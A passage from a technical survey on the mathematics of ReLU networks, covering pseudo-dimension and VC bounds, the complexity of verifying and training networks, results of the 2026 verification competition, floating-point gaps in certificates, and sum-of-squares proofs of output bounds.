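The factor $p^2$ arises because the number of sign conditions left after elimination can grow exponentially with $p$. The logarithm of this number contributes one factor of $p$, and Goldberg and Jerrum's theorem contributes the other.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, avoid the extra factor. They don't need a formula for the answer. It is enough to divide the space of hyperparameters into connected cells on which the answer stays the same, and for this they need far fewer polynomials. Their bound is

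$$O\bigl(p\log T+pd\log(M+d)+pd\log\Delta\bigr).$$

They also construct objectives for which the pseudo-dimension is of order $p\log T$ or $pd\log(1+M/d)$, and Le and colleagues had already shown that it can be of order $pd\log\Delta$. The new bound is therefore tight in $T$ and $\Delta$, and nearly tight in $M$.

In practice we usually judge a hyperparameter on separate validation data. Nguyen and Nguyen's upper bound covers this case too, though their lower bounds don't, but its largest term then grows like $pd^2$. With a million parameters, $d^2$ is $10^{12}$, so the guarantee is useful mainly for small models such as regressions with few features.

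### Equations that the outputs must satisfy

So far we have only used the signs of the network's outputs. When several inputs share an activation pattern, their exact outputs also satisfy equations that hold for all weights in the region. Alexandr and Montúfar derive many of these equations.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no constants, and suppose that only the first hidden unit is on for both of our data points. Let its value be $h_1$ on the first data point and $h_2$ on the second, and let its outgoing weights be $u$ and $v$. The outputs are then $(uh_1,vh_1)$ and $(uh_2,vh_2)$. Writing $y_{ij}$ for output $i$ on data point $j$, we have

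$$y_{11}y_{22}-y_{12}y_{21}=uh_1\cdot vh_2-uh_2\cdot vh_1=0.$$

However we choose the weights within this region, the network can't output $(1,0)$ on one point and $(0,1)$ on the other.

Suppose that all the data points share one activation pattern, and let $r$ be the smallest number of active units in any hidden layer. The outputs are then a linear function of the values of those $r$ units, so the matrix of outputs has rank at most $r$, and every $(r+1)\times(r+1)$ submatrix has determinant zero. If there are more data points than inputs, the outputs also satisfy linear equations. For example, if one data point is the sum of two others, its outputs are the sum of theirs. Alexandr and Montúfar prove that, for data points in general position, all other polynomial equations satisfied by the outputs follow from these.

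With ten inputs, ten outputs, ten data points and $r=3$, the possible outputs form a set of dimension 51 in a space of dimension 100.

Suppose the data points fall into two groups with different activation patterns in a network with one hidden layer, where $r_1$ units are on for the first group, $r_2$ for the second and $s$ for both. The network multiplies the inputs in the first group by a matrix $M_1$ and those in the second by $M_2$. The shared units contribute the same term to both matrices, so they cancel in the difference $M_1-M_2$, whose rank is at most $r_1+r_2-2s$. If only one unit switches between the groups, this rank is at most 1.

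In an example with four inputs, four hidden units, four outputs, and two patterns that share two of their three active units, the pairs $(M_1,M_2)$ form a 26-dimensional set in a 32-dimensional space. Alexandr and Montúfar conjecture that rank conditions like these generate all the equations for two patterns and one hidden layer.

These equations don't improve the VC bounds for a network with one output, because its output matrix has a single row and so satisfies the rank condition whenever at least one unit is active. The equations also give only some of the constraints on a region's outputs, since the weights must satisfy the sign conditions that define the region.

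### What the bound means for a trained network

A VC bound leads to a guarantee about learning. Suppose that some choice of weights labels every input correctly, and that we find weights that fit all our training examples. If the VC dimension is $V$, then a number of examples of order

$$\frac{V\log(1/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough for the network to mislabel at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new inputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This holds for every distribution of inputs and every training method that fits the examples, provided that the new inputs come from the same distribution. Conversely, for any training method there is some distribution on which it needs a number of examples of order at least $V/\varepsilon$.

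For the network with 881 weights and an error of 10 percent, the guarantee requires several hundred thousand examples, not counting the constant factor. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that these bounds become informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters. Many networks in use have far more parameters than examples and can fit arbitrary labels, yet generalize well on natural data.

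This doesn't contradict the theorem. A large VC dimension implies that some distribution would mislead the network, but natural data may be nothing like that distribution. The VC dimension also depends only on the architecture, so it is the same for a network that learned correct labels and one of the same architecture that memorized random labels.

Even when there are enough examples, the theorems often describe the rate at which the error shrinks more accurately than its size. Yunfei Yang chooses the network's size to suit the number of examples $n$ and bounds the average squared error in regression by a constant times $n^{-2s/(d+2s)}(\log n)^4$. For $d=2$, $s=1$ and a million examples, the first factor is 0.001 but the second is about 36,000.

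We can get a more informative measure by looking only at weights near those that training found. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, study the functional dimension, which is the number of independent directions of change in the weights that change the function. It varies across weight space. In the network $w_3\max(0,w_1x)+w_4\max(0,w_2x)$, it is 2 when $w_1$ and $w_2$ have opposite signs, since we can adjust the slopes for positive and negative inputs separately. If both are positive, the output is zero for all negative inputs, and the function depends only on its slope for positive inputs, $w_3w_1+w_4w_2$, so the functional dimension is 1.

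Grigsby and Lindsey also define a local version of the VC dimension, which considers only arbitrarily small changes to the weights. They prove that it is at least as large as the functional dimension for almost all weights, and conjecture that the two are equal. They expect the local version to lead to generalization bounds that depend on which weights training finds, but leave those bounds for future work.

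## Checking a property of a network exactly

Verification means proving that a trained network's output satisfies a stated condition for every input in a given set, or finding a counterexample, an input in the set that breaks the condition. We may want such a proof for a network that helps steer an aircraft, because a generalization bound limits how often the network errs on new inputs but can't rule out an error on any particular one.

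A typical robustness question is whether the network's label for a correctly labeled image can change when every pixel may change by a small amount. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, pose this as a minimization for each wrong class, over all allowed images, of the right class's score minus the wrong class's score. If all these minimums are positive, no allowed change can alter the label.

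Testing can find a counterexample, but it can't prove that none exists, because the set of inputs is usually infinite. So we need a verifier, a program that checks the whole set at once. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. An exact method is both sound and complete.

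### One small problem per piece

Suppose we want an upper bound on $\max(0,x_1,x_2)-x_1$ when both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. We subtract $x_1$ from each of the three affine pieces we already have for $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, then maximize each result over the part of the square where that piece applies. Each maximization is a linear program.

| Part of the square | Function there | Largest value | Reached at |
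|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1\ge0,\ x_1\ge x_2$ | $0$ | 0 | every point |
| $x_1\le0,\ x_2\le0$ | $-x_1$ | 1 | $(-1,0)$, for example |
| $x_2\ge0,\ x_2\ge x_1$ | $x_2-x_1$ | 2 | $(-1,1)$ |

The bound 2 therefore holds on the whole square. The bound 1 fails, and the third linear program also gives us the counterexample $(-1,1)$.

The same method works for any network with a finite description. For each piece, we check whether any input in the set satisfies the piece's sign conditions and violates the property. If no piece has such an input, we have proved the property. For a ReLU network and a set with flat sides, we can do every check with linear programs. If the pieces or boundaries are curved, each check requires determining whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution.

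### Why an answer always exists

We can always decide such systems too, at least in principle. Alfred Tarski proved that a single procedure can decide the truth of any statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there exists". "Every input in this set gives an acceptable output" is a statement of this kind whenever the network is piecewise polynomial with rational weights and polynomials define the set and the condition. (Nobody knows whether the theorem extends to statements that also use the exponential function.)

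The procedure is quantifier elimination, which removed the model parameters from the hyperparameter problem in the previous section. It is far too slow for networks, because the number of polynomials can grow very quickly as variables are removed, and even a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 variables. The usual version, cylindrical algebraic decomposition, removes one variable at a time. At each step it must find where the polynomials' boundaries cross, so each pair of polynomials can produce a new one in the remaining variables. Counting only these, ten polynomials in five variables can become 45 in four variables, 990 in three, 489,555 in two and about 120 billion in one.

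Faster procedures exist for statements that rarely switch between "for every" and "there exists". *On the Complexity of Identification in Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) credits Renegar with proving that polynomial memory is enough when the number of switches is fixed. This result covers verification questions, which have no switches, but a computation that uses polynomial memory can still take exponential time.

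### Why ReLU networks are still hard to verify

For a ReLU network with fixed weights, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, a result that Szász and colleagues credit to Katz and others in 2017. If a counterexample exists, its activation pattern is a short proof of that, because once we know which units are on, a single linear program can find a counterexample. But a network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ patterns, and we don't know which one to try.

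The other half is that verification can express logical puzzles. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that turn formulas such as "($p$ or not $q$ or $r$) and ..." into networks with one hidden layer. Here is one way to do it. We give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true. For the clause "$p$ or not $q$ or $r$" we use the unit

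$$\max(0,\;q-p-r).$$

When the inputs are zeros and ones, the unit for each clause equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output, $y_1$, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so $y_1\ge1$ exactly when every clause is true.

The network also has to exclude fractions, since setting every input to 1/2 would satisfy any formula with three terms per clause. For each variable $x$, we therefore add

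$$\max(0,x)-\max(0,2x-1)$$

to a second output, $y_2$. This expression rises from 0 to 1/2 and falls back to 0, so it is zero only at $x=0$ and $x=1$. The condition $y_2\le0$ then leaves only the corners of the cube of inputs. An input with $y_1\ge1$ and $y_2\le0$ exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

A formula with 100 variables and 500 clauses becomes a network with 700 hidden units, and its input cube has $2^{100}$ corners. No known method solves every such problem in less than exponential time, and most researchers believe none exists. A counterexample is always easy to check, but a proof that none exists can be extremely long.

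Checking a property exactly is hard only when the number of inputs or the depth can grow. If both are fixed, the number of regions grows only polynomially with the width, so we can list them all in polynomial time.

### When the weights are unknown too

In training, the data points are fixed, and we ask whether any choice of weights brings the total error down to a given target. The pieces are then polynomials in the weights, so linear programs are no longer enough.

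The right measure of difficulty here is the existential theory of the reals. This is the set of all true statements of the form "there exist real numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ such that ...", followed by polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) defines the class $\exists\mathbb R$ as all problems that can be translated into such statements in polynomial time. A problem is $\exists\mathbb R$-complete if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it in polynomial time. One example, which *The Nesting Bird Box Problem is ER-complete* (2026) uses as a definition, is deciding whether a polynomial with integer coefficients has a real root.

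Equations alone are enough because we can rewrite inequalities as equations. For example, $x<y$ holds exactly when some $z$ satisfies $(y-x)z^2=1$. Equations can also express logical formulas, with $p=1$ for "true" and $p=0$ for "false", so $\exists\mathbb R$ contains NP. Most researchers believe that it is strictly larger. A solution to a logical formula is a short list of zeros and ones, while a solution to a polynomial equation may be an irrational number with no short exact form that we could check.

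*Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* proves that training is ∃R-complete even for networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs. The proof uses systems of equations of two kinds, $X+Y=Z$ and $XY=1$, which are enough to express every problem in the class. It converts each system into a set of data points that a network with a given number of hidden units can fit exactly if and only if the equations have a solution.

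Each variable corresponds to a strip of the plane. Data points on twelve parallel lines force the network's output to climb from 0 to 6 across the strip and then return to 0, but they leave the slope $s$ of the climb free. The variable's value is $X=s-1$. Where the strips for $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ cross, there is a point at which the output is

$$(4+X)+(4+Y)+(2-Z).$$

A data point there with the label 10 forces $X+Y=Z$. A different arrangement of points forces $XY=1$. As a result, some data sets can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

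Computers don't store irrational weights, so in *Why ReLU?* (2026), Doron-Arad and Mossel require the weights to be fractions whose length is at most polynomial in the size of the problem. Training a ReLU network to a target error is then NP-complete, so it drops to the same level as verification. With polynomial activations of degree 2 or more, training deep networks is #P-hard, which most researchers believe is much harder. A ReLU never lengthens a number, but each squaring roughly doubles the number of digits, so squaring the number 3 thirty times in a row gives a result with about 1.7 billion binary digits.

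These results all describe the worst case. *Oracle Separations for RPH* (2025) notes that people successfully train enormous networks, and attributes this to redundant architectures, diverse data and decades of accumulated tricks.

### How solvers avoid listing the pieces

Practical verifiers work from the layered description and examine as few activation patterns as they can. They first compute lower and upper bounds, $\ell$ and $u$, for each pre-activation $z$ over the set of inputs. Only the undecided ReLUs, those with $\ell<0<u$, need further work.

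The simplest approach is case-splitting, which branches on the sign of one undecided ReLU at a time and drops impossible cases, as we did when writing out a description. Each assumption often decides other units too. NeuralSAT, one of the verifiers in the 2026 competition, also records any combination of on and off states that leads to a contradiction and never tries that combination again. This technique comes from programs that solve logical puzzles.

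A second approach hands the choice to a general-purpose optimizer. For each undecided ReLU, we introduce a variable $\delta$ that must be 0 or 1, and write $y=\max(0,z)$ as

$$y\ge0,\qquad y\ge z,\qquad y\le u\,\delta,\qquad y\le z-\ell(1-\delta).$$

If $\delta=1$, the conditions force $y=z$ and $z\ge0$. If $\delta=0$, they force $y=0$ and $z\le0$. The whole network becomes a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Commercial solvers can handle networks with a modest number of undecided units.

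The third approach, branch and bound, has won the recent competitions. It replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines above and below its graph. From above, we use the line that joins the two ends of the graph:

$$\max(0,z)\le\frac{u\,(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

Any line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is a lower bound on the ReLU. Substituting the linear bounds layer by layer gives an affine bound on the output, and maximizing an affine function over a box takes almost no time.

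We can try this on $y=\max(0,a+b-c)$, the network from earlier that computes $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, with $a=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, $b=\max(0,x_2)$ and $c=\max(0,-x_2)$. On the square, all four units are undecided. If we use only the ranges of the units, then $a\le2$, $b\le1$ and $c\ge0$, so $y$ is at most 3 and $y-x_1$ is at most 4. The lines give

$$a\le\frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1,\qquad b\le\frac{x_2+1}{2},\qquad c\ge0,$$

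and adding them up gives $a+b-c\le\frac{x_1}{2}+\frac32$. The terms in $x_2$ cancel, which couldn't happen when we used only the ranges. This pre-activation lies between $-1$ and 2, so the line above the last ReLU gives $y\le\frac{x_1}{3}+\frac53$, and therefore $y-x_1\le\frac73$.

That is not quite enough to prove the bound 2, so we split on the last unit. If it is on, then $y=a+b-c$ and

$$y-x_1\le\frac32-\frac{x_1}{2}\le2.$$

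If it is off, $y-x_1=-x_1\le1$. The bound holds in both cases, so the proof is finished after one split, with no linear program and three units still undecided.

When a bound is too loose, the solver splits again. Once every unit is decided, the bound comes from an exact piece, so the search always ends, though in the worst case it must go through every pattern. In parallel, most solvers look for counterexamples by changing inputs in small steps that increase the violation.

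The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, improves on this by running many cases at once on graphics processors, adjusting the slopes $\alpha$ to tighten the bounds, and adding further linear constraints that it derives during the search. For smaller networks it also uses the mixed-integer encoding. If the network has only a few inputs, splitting the input box into smaller boxes can be more efficient than splitting on units, and the verifier PyRAT does this.

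Linear bounds work well when the allowed inputs form a box but poorly when they form a ball, which limits the total change across all the pixels. Chiu and colleagues explain that the usual method first encloses the ball in a box, whose corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface, where $n$ is the number of inputs. For a color image with 3,072 inputs, they are about 55 times as far. On a network with 65,000 units, existing linear-bound methods verified at most 6% of the images, while adding a semidefinite relaxation raised the share to 63.5%.

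### What the solvers achieved in 2026

The yearly competition VNN-COMP runs all verifiers on the same questions, with hardware of equal cost and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eight teams took part in 2025, and the regular track had 16 groups of questions (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools and 24 groups for 2026.

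In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. About a third of the questions concern one family of tiny networks that classify sentences, and without those questions it solved 91%. The table gives its results on eight of the groups.

| Group | Weights and constants | Inputs | Questions | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
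| Aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Logical formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Images (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 84.4% |
| Images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Images (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
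| Images (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since the largest network is one of the easiest to check and one of the smallest is the hardest. Some of the VGGNet-16 questions let only one pixel change, which leaves most units decided. The transformers use softmax, which isn't piecewise polynomial. The organizers also chose questions differently for each group. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, they removed images that a basic linear bound could already verify, so the shares would be higher on ordinary images.

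When researchers first posed the questions about aircraft collisions, some took days to answer and others never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186, each within a limit of 116 seconds. Four of the tools also handled the logical formulas taken directly from the proof of NP-hardness, because these have at most 100 variables, which is small for modern search methods.

Newer questions are harder. One set concerns image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The organizers gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, and it left 2,994 undecided. The competition used 60 of these questions, deliberately including many hard ones, and the best tool solved 63%.

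The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions. Two researchers at Stony Brook University produced it in two months using Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8.

A tool's share of solved questions is meaningful only if its answers are right, but a false proof earns full points unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool named ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The organizers had removed most transformer questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof in this group was unlikely to be caught. ACT also gave ten wrong answers in other groups.

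### A proof about real numbers and a program that rounds

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with real numbers. The network that runs on a computer rounds after every operation. Take the tiny network

$$\max(0,\;x+2^{24})-2^{24}.$$

At $x=1$ the network's exact output is 1. The common 32-bit format keeps only 24 significant binary digits, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$ and the program returns 0. A proof that the exact output at $x=1$ is at least 1/2 would therefore be correct, but the program's output would not satisfy that bound.

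Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. The verifier bounds how fast the gap between the top score and each other score can shrink as the image changes. If each gap is larger than its bound times the allowed distance $\varepsilon$, the verifier certifies the image as robust. It has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes with exact fractions, so its own calculations involve no rounding.

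For three ordinary networks, Murray still found pairs of inputs that contradict a certificate, but the inputs in each pair were only between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$ apart. At the distances people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits, a search among real images with whole-number pixel values found no contradiction. The rounding errors of these networks are tiny, and most images pass the check by a comfortable margin.

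Murray then changed one of the networks. He added a million to the constant of every unit in the last hidden layer and adjusted the output constants to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and the accuracy on digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so the rounding errors became about a million times larger. The verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at distance 0.3, and for 24 of these the search found an image within that distance that the running program labels differently. After similar changes to the two other networks, the search found 204 and 370 false certificates. It could have missed some, so the true numbers may be higher.

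The verifier analyzed its function correctly, but its certificates were false because the program computes a different function, with rounding errors that the verifier's calculation does not account for. Murray bounds how far rounding can move the output anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ and requires that much extra margin before certifying. His new verifier rejects every certificate that the search had refuted, and it certifies nearly as many images as before on every model except the CIFAR-10 model.

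*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already constructed counterexamples to the proofs of two verifiers. Szász and colleagues add that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which parallel hardware can change from one run to the next. A proof about the running program would have to cover every order that can occur.

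The rules of VNN-COMP now account for this difficulty. The organizers run each counterexample through one fixed program. If the program's output breaks the condition only when they allow a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against another tool that claims a proof.

We could instead verify the program itself, using tools for ordinary software that model every rounding step. These tools are still weak on networks. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight of them on 912 tasks. CBMC gave the most correct answers, with 375 right and 69 wrong in its best configuration. ESBMC gave no wrong answers in two of its three configurations, but it decided at most 162 tasks in those two.

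## Proving a property with sums of squares

The solvers in the previous section prove a property by splitting it into cases. Sometimes we can prove the same property without cases, by writing down a single polynomial identity that anyone can check by expanding it. This is possible because the graph of a ReLU is itself a semi-algebraic set. We have $y=\max(0,v)$ exactly when

$$y\ge0,\qquad y-v\ge0,\qquad y(y-v)=0.$$

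The equation holds only when $y=0$ or $y=v$. If $v$ is positive, $y=0$ violates the second condition, and if $v$ is negative, $y=v$ violates the first.

With this encoding, a network with 300 ReLUs becomes 300 quadratic equations and 600 linear inequalities, however many activation patterns it has. Finding the largest value of an output is then a polynomial optimization problem, in which we maximize a polynomial subject to polynomial equations and inequalities without listing the pieces.

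The units don't have to form layers. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, study networks whose hidden values $z$ solve $z=\max(0,Wz+Ux+u)$. Because $z$ appears on both sides, we can't work through such a network one layer at a time, but the encoding is the same as before, with $Wz+Ux+u$ in place of $v$.

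### A certificate by hand

Suppose $v$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and we want to prove that $y\le\frac{v+1}2$. This is the straight line above the ReLU that branch and bound uses. The following identity proves it:

$$\frac{v+1}{2}-y=\frac14(1+v-2y)^2+\frac14(1-v^2)-y(y-v).$$

Expanding the right side gives the left side for all real numbers $v$ and $y$, whether or not $y=\max(0,v)$. The first term on the right is a square, so it is never negative. The second is at least zero because $v$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The third is zero because the ReLU sets $y=\max(0,v)$. The left side is therefore at least zero, which is the claim.

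An identity of this kind is a sum-of-squares certificate. We can also use it to find where the bound is reached, because every term must be zero there. Here, the second term is zero at $v=\pm1$, and the square is then zero at $y=0$ for $v=-1$ and at $y=1$ for $v=1$.

The method also works for whole networks. In the previous section, linear bounds proved only that $\max(0,x_1,x_2)-x_1\le\frac73$ on the square where both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$. Proving the true bound, 2, took a split into two cases. The network computes $y=\max(0,a+b-c)$ with $a=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, and since $b-c=x_2$, the last pre-activation is $a+x_2$. The two ReLU equations are $a(a-x_1+x_2)=0$ and $y(y-a-x_2)=0$. Then

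$$\begin{aligned}2-(y-x_1)={}&\tfrac14(2y-a-x_2-1)^2+\tfrac14(x_1+1)^2+\tfrac18(x_1+x_2-a)^2+\tfrac18(a-x_1+x_2-2)^2\\&+\tfrac12(1-x_1^2)+\tfrac12(1-x_2^2)-y(y-a-x_2)-\tfrac12a(a-x_1+x_2).\end{aligned}$$

The four squares and the next two terms are at least zero, and the last two terms are zero, so $y-x_1\le2$ on the whole input square, without splitting it. All four squares are zero at $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$, where $y-x_1$ reaches 2.

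### The general form

Suppose we want to prove that a polynomial $f$ is at most $\gamma$ on the set where $g_1,\dots,g_m$ are at least zero and $h_1,\dots,h_s$ are zero. We look for an identity

$$\gamma-f=\sigma_0+\sum_i\sigma_i\,g_i+\sum_j\tau_j\,h_j,$$

in which every $\sigma_i$ is a sum of squares of polynomials and the $\tau_j$ are any polynomials. In the first example, $\sigma_0$ is the square, $g_1=1-v^2$ has the multiplier $\frac14$, and $h_1=y(y-v)$ has the multiplier $-1$.

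Every such identity proves that $f\le\gamma$ on the set, because there the terms with $h_j$ vanish and the others are at least zero. If we search badly or stop early, $\gamma$ may be larger than necessary, but the bound still holds.

Some polynomials are non-negative everywhere without being sums of squares. The standard example is Motzkin's polynomial $x^4y^2+x^2y^4+1-3x^2y^2$. But Putinar proved in 1993 that an identity of this form exists for every polynomial that is strictly positive on the set, provided the set satisfies a condition slightly stronger than being closed and bounded. We can meet this condition by adding the constraint $M-\|z\|^2\ge0$ for a large enough $M$, where $z$ lists all the variables. So a certificate exists for every $\gamma$ above the true maximum of $f$.

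Putinar's theorem doesn't bound the degree of the polynomials in the certificate. In 2001, Lasserre turned the theorem into a method by limiting their degree. At relaxation order $\omega$, no term on the right side may have degree above $2\omega$. Let $\gamma^{(\omega)}$ be the smallest upper bound that we can prove at this order. Every certificate allowed at one order is also allowed at higher orders, so $\gamma^{(\omega)}$ never increases as $\omega$ grows, and by Putinar's theorem it approaches the true maximum. For most problems some finite order gives the exact maximum, but we usually can't tell in advance which one.

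The required order can depend on how we write the constraints. Both certificates above have order 1, because all their terms have degree at most 2. Suppose we replace $1-v^2\ge0$ by the two conditions $1+v\ge0$ and $1-v\ge0$, which describe the same interval. Order 1 then gives no upper bound on $y$ at all. The multipliers of linear conditions must now be constants, so nothing can cancel the $v^2$ that comes from a square containing $v$. The squares therefore can't contain $v$, and then nothing can cancel the $vy$ in $y(y-v)$, so we can't use that equation either. We are left with $y\ge0$ and $y-v\ge0$, which only bound $y$ from below. At order 2 the problem disappears, since

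$$1-v^2=\tfrac12(1+v)^2(1-v)+\tfrac12(1-v)^2(1+v).$$

### How a computer finds the certificate

A symmetric matrix $G$ is positive semidefinite if $w^{\mathsf T}Gw\ge0$ for every vector $w$. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when we can write it as $m^{\mathsf T}Gm$, where $m$ lists the monomials up to half its degree and $G$ is positive semidefinite. For the square in the first example,

$$\frac14(1+v-2y)^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&v&y\end{pmatrix}\;\frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-2\\1&1&-2\\-2&-2&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\v\\y\end{pmatrix}.$$

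Matching the coefficients on the two sides of a certificate gives linear equations in $\gamma$ and the entries of the unknown matrices. Minimizing a linear function subject to linear equations, with matrices that must be positive semidefinite, is a semidefinite program. Standard software solves such programs well when the matrices are small.

The software works with rounded numbers, so the identity it returns holds only approximately. In an example from *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026), the coefficients on the two sides differ by at most $1.49\times10^{-8}$. The example has five variables, each at most 1.5 in absolute value, and 126 possible monomials of degree at most 4, so the total error is at most about 0.00001. Raising $\gamma$ by that much turns the approximate identity into a proof, as long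 as the matrices are exactly positive semidefinite.

The amount of computation is a much bigger problem. With $n$ variables, the largest matrix at order $\omega$ has $\binom{n+\omega}{\omega}$ rows, as Magron and Wang (2022) explain in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*.

| Variables | Rows at order 1 | Rows at order 2 | Rows at order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 66 | 286 |
| 100 | 101 | 5,151 | 176,851 |
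| 1,284 | 1,285 | 826,255 | about 354 million |

The last row is for a network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. Storing its matrix at order 2 takes about 2.7 terabytes, and the time the usual solvers need for each step grows at least as the cube of the number of rows in the matrix.

We can often avoid the large matrix if each constraint involves only a few variables. Magron and Wang's book is about methods that divide the variables into overlapping groups and use a small matrix for each group. At order 2, the matrix for a group of ten variables has only 66 rows. These methods work poorly for fully connected layers. Every unit in such a layer depends on every input, so a group must contain all the inputs.

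### Bounding how fast the output can change

These certificates can bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. The verifier that Murray tested uses such a bound on the gaps between scores to certify images.

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, encode the slope of a ReLU as well as its value. The slope $s$ at a pre-activation $v$ satisfies

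$$s(s-1)=0,\qquad (s-\tfrac12)\,v\ge0.$$

The equation makes $s$ either 0 or 1, and the inequality makes it 1 when $v$ is positive and 0 when $v$ is negative. At $v=0$ both values are allowed, and the paper proves that the resulting bound is still valid. An earlier method based on linear programs only required the slope to lie between 0 and 1.

For changes that move each input by at most some fixed amount, the constant for a network with one hidden layer is the largest value of $t^{\mathsf T}A^{\mathsf T}\mathrm{diag}(s)\,c$, where $A$ contains the weights into that layer, $c$ contains the weights out of it, $t$ has entries between $-1$ and $1$, and $s$ lists the slopes of the units. This expression is a quadratic polynomial in $t$ and $s$. Using order 2 for all the variables together is infeasible, so Chen and colleagues keep one large matrix of order 1 and add small matrices of order 2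 for pairs of closely related variables, such as the slope and the pre-activation of the same unit.

For a random, fully connected network with 80 inputs and 80 hidden units, the compromise gave an upper bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds. The linear programs gave 4.68 in 71 seconds, and a more accurate version of them ran out of memory. The largest slope among 50,000 random inputs was 1.86, so the true constant is between 1.86 and 2.68. When the weight matrix had many zeros, the more accurate linear programs gave slightly tighter bounds than the compromise but were much slower.

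The second network classifies handwritten digits and has 784 inputs and 500 hidden units. Order 1 alone gave a bound of 17.85 on the slope in 48 minutes, and the compromise gave 14.56 in 3.4 hours. The largest sampled slope was 9.69, so the better bound is at most about 50% too high. The linear programs ran out of memory.

Once we have the constants for each pair of digits, checking an image takes only a few subtractions. With each pixel allowed to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, this method certified 67.6% of the 10,000 test images, compared with 65% for an earlier method.

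A modest improvement in the constant can greatly increase the number of certified points. Chen and colleagues tested a classifier with 80 inputs that separates points near two spheres, using a million random points and changes of up to 0.05 per input. They certified 37% of the points with their constant and none with the constant from the linear programs.

### Adding products that can't be negative

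A semidefinite program has a partner problem, its dual, which shows what a relaxation leaves out. Let $z$ be the vector that lists 1 and all the variables. At order 1, the dual uses a matrix $P$ with an entry for each product of two entries of $z$. For a run of the network, $P=zz^{\mathsf T}$. The relaxation requires $P$ to satisfy the network's conditions and to be positive semidefinite, but not to come from a single run, so it allows some matrices that no input produces.

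We can rule out many of these matrices by using the signs of products. For each ReLU, $y$ and $y'=y-v$ are both at least zero, so the product of any two such numbers is also at least zero, even if they belong to different units. The network for $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ shows how this helps. Our certificate relied on $b-c=x_2$, which we noticed ourselves. Write $b'=b-x_2$ and $c'=c+x_2$. Then $c-b'=c'-b$, and therefore

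$$(c-b')^2=(c-b')(c'-b)=cc'+bb'-bc-b'c'.$$

The ReLU equations say that $bb'=0$ and $cc'=0$. If $bc$ and $b'c'$ are also nonnegative, the square is at most zero, so $c=b'$ and therefore $b-c=x_2$. The plain relaxation doesn't include these sign conditions, so this argument doesn't work there. Adding them lets us prove the bound of 2 for the whole network without any preparation.

A doubly non-negative matrix is positive semidefinite and has no negative entries. In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compared the relaxation that uses such matrices with the plain one. They generated 100 random networks for each of several shapes, all with two inputs and small hidden layers, and computed the exact answers with a mixed-integer solver. The plain relaxation became looser as the networks grew wider and deeper. The doubly non-negative relaxation was exact in all but two instances.

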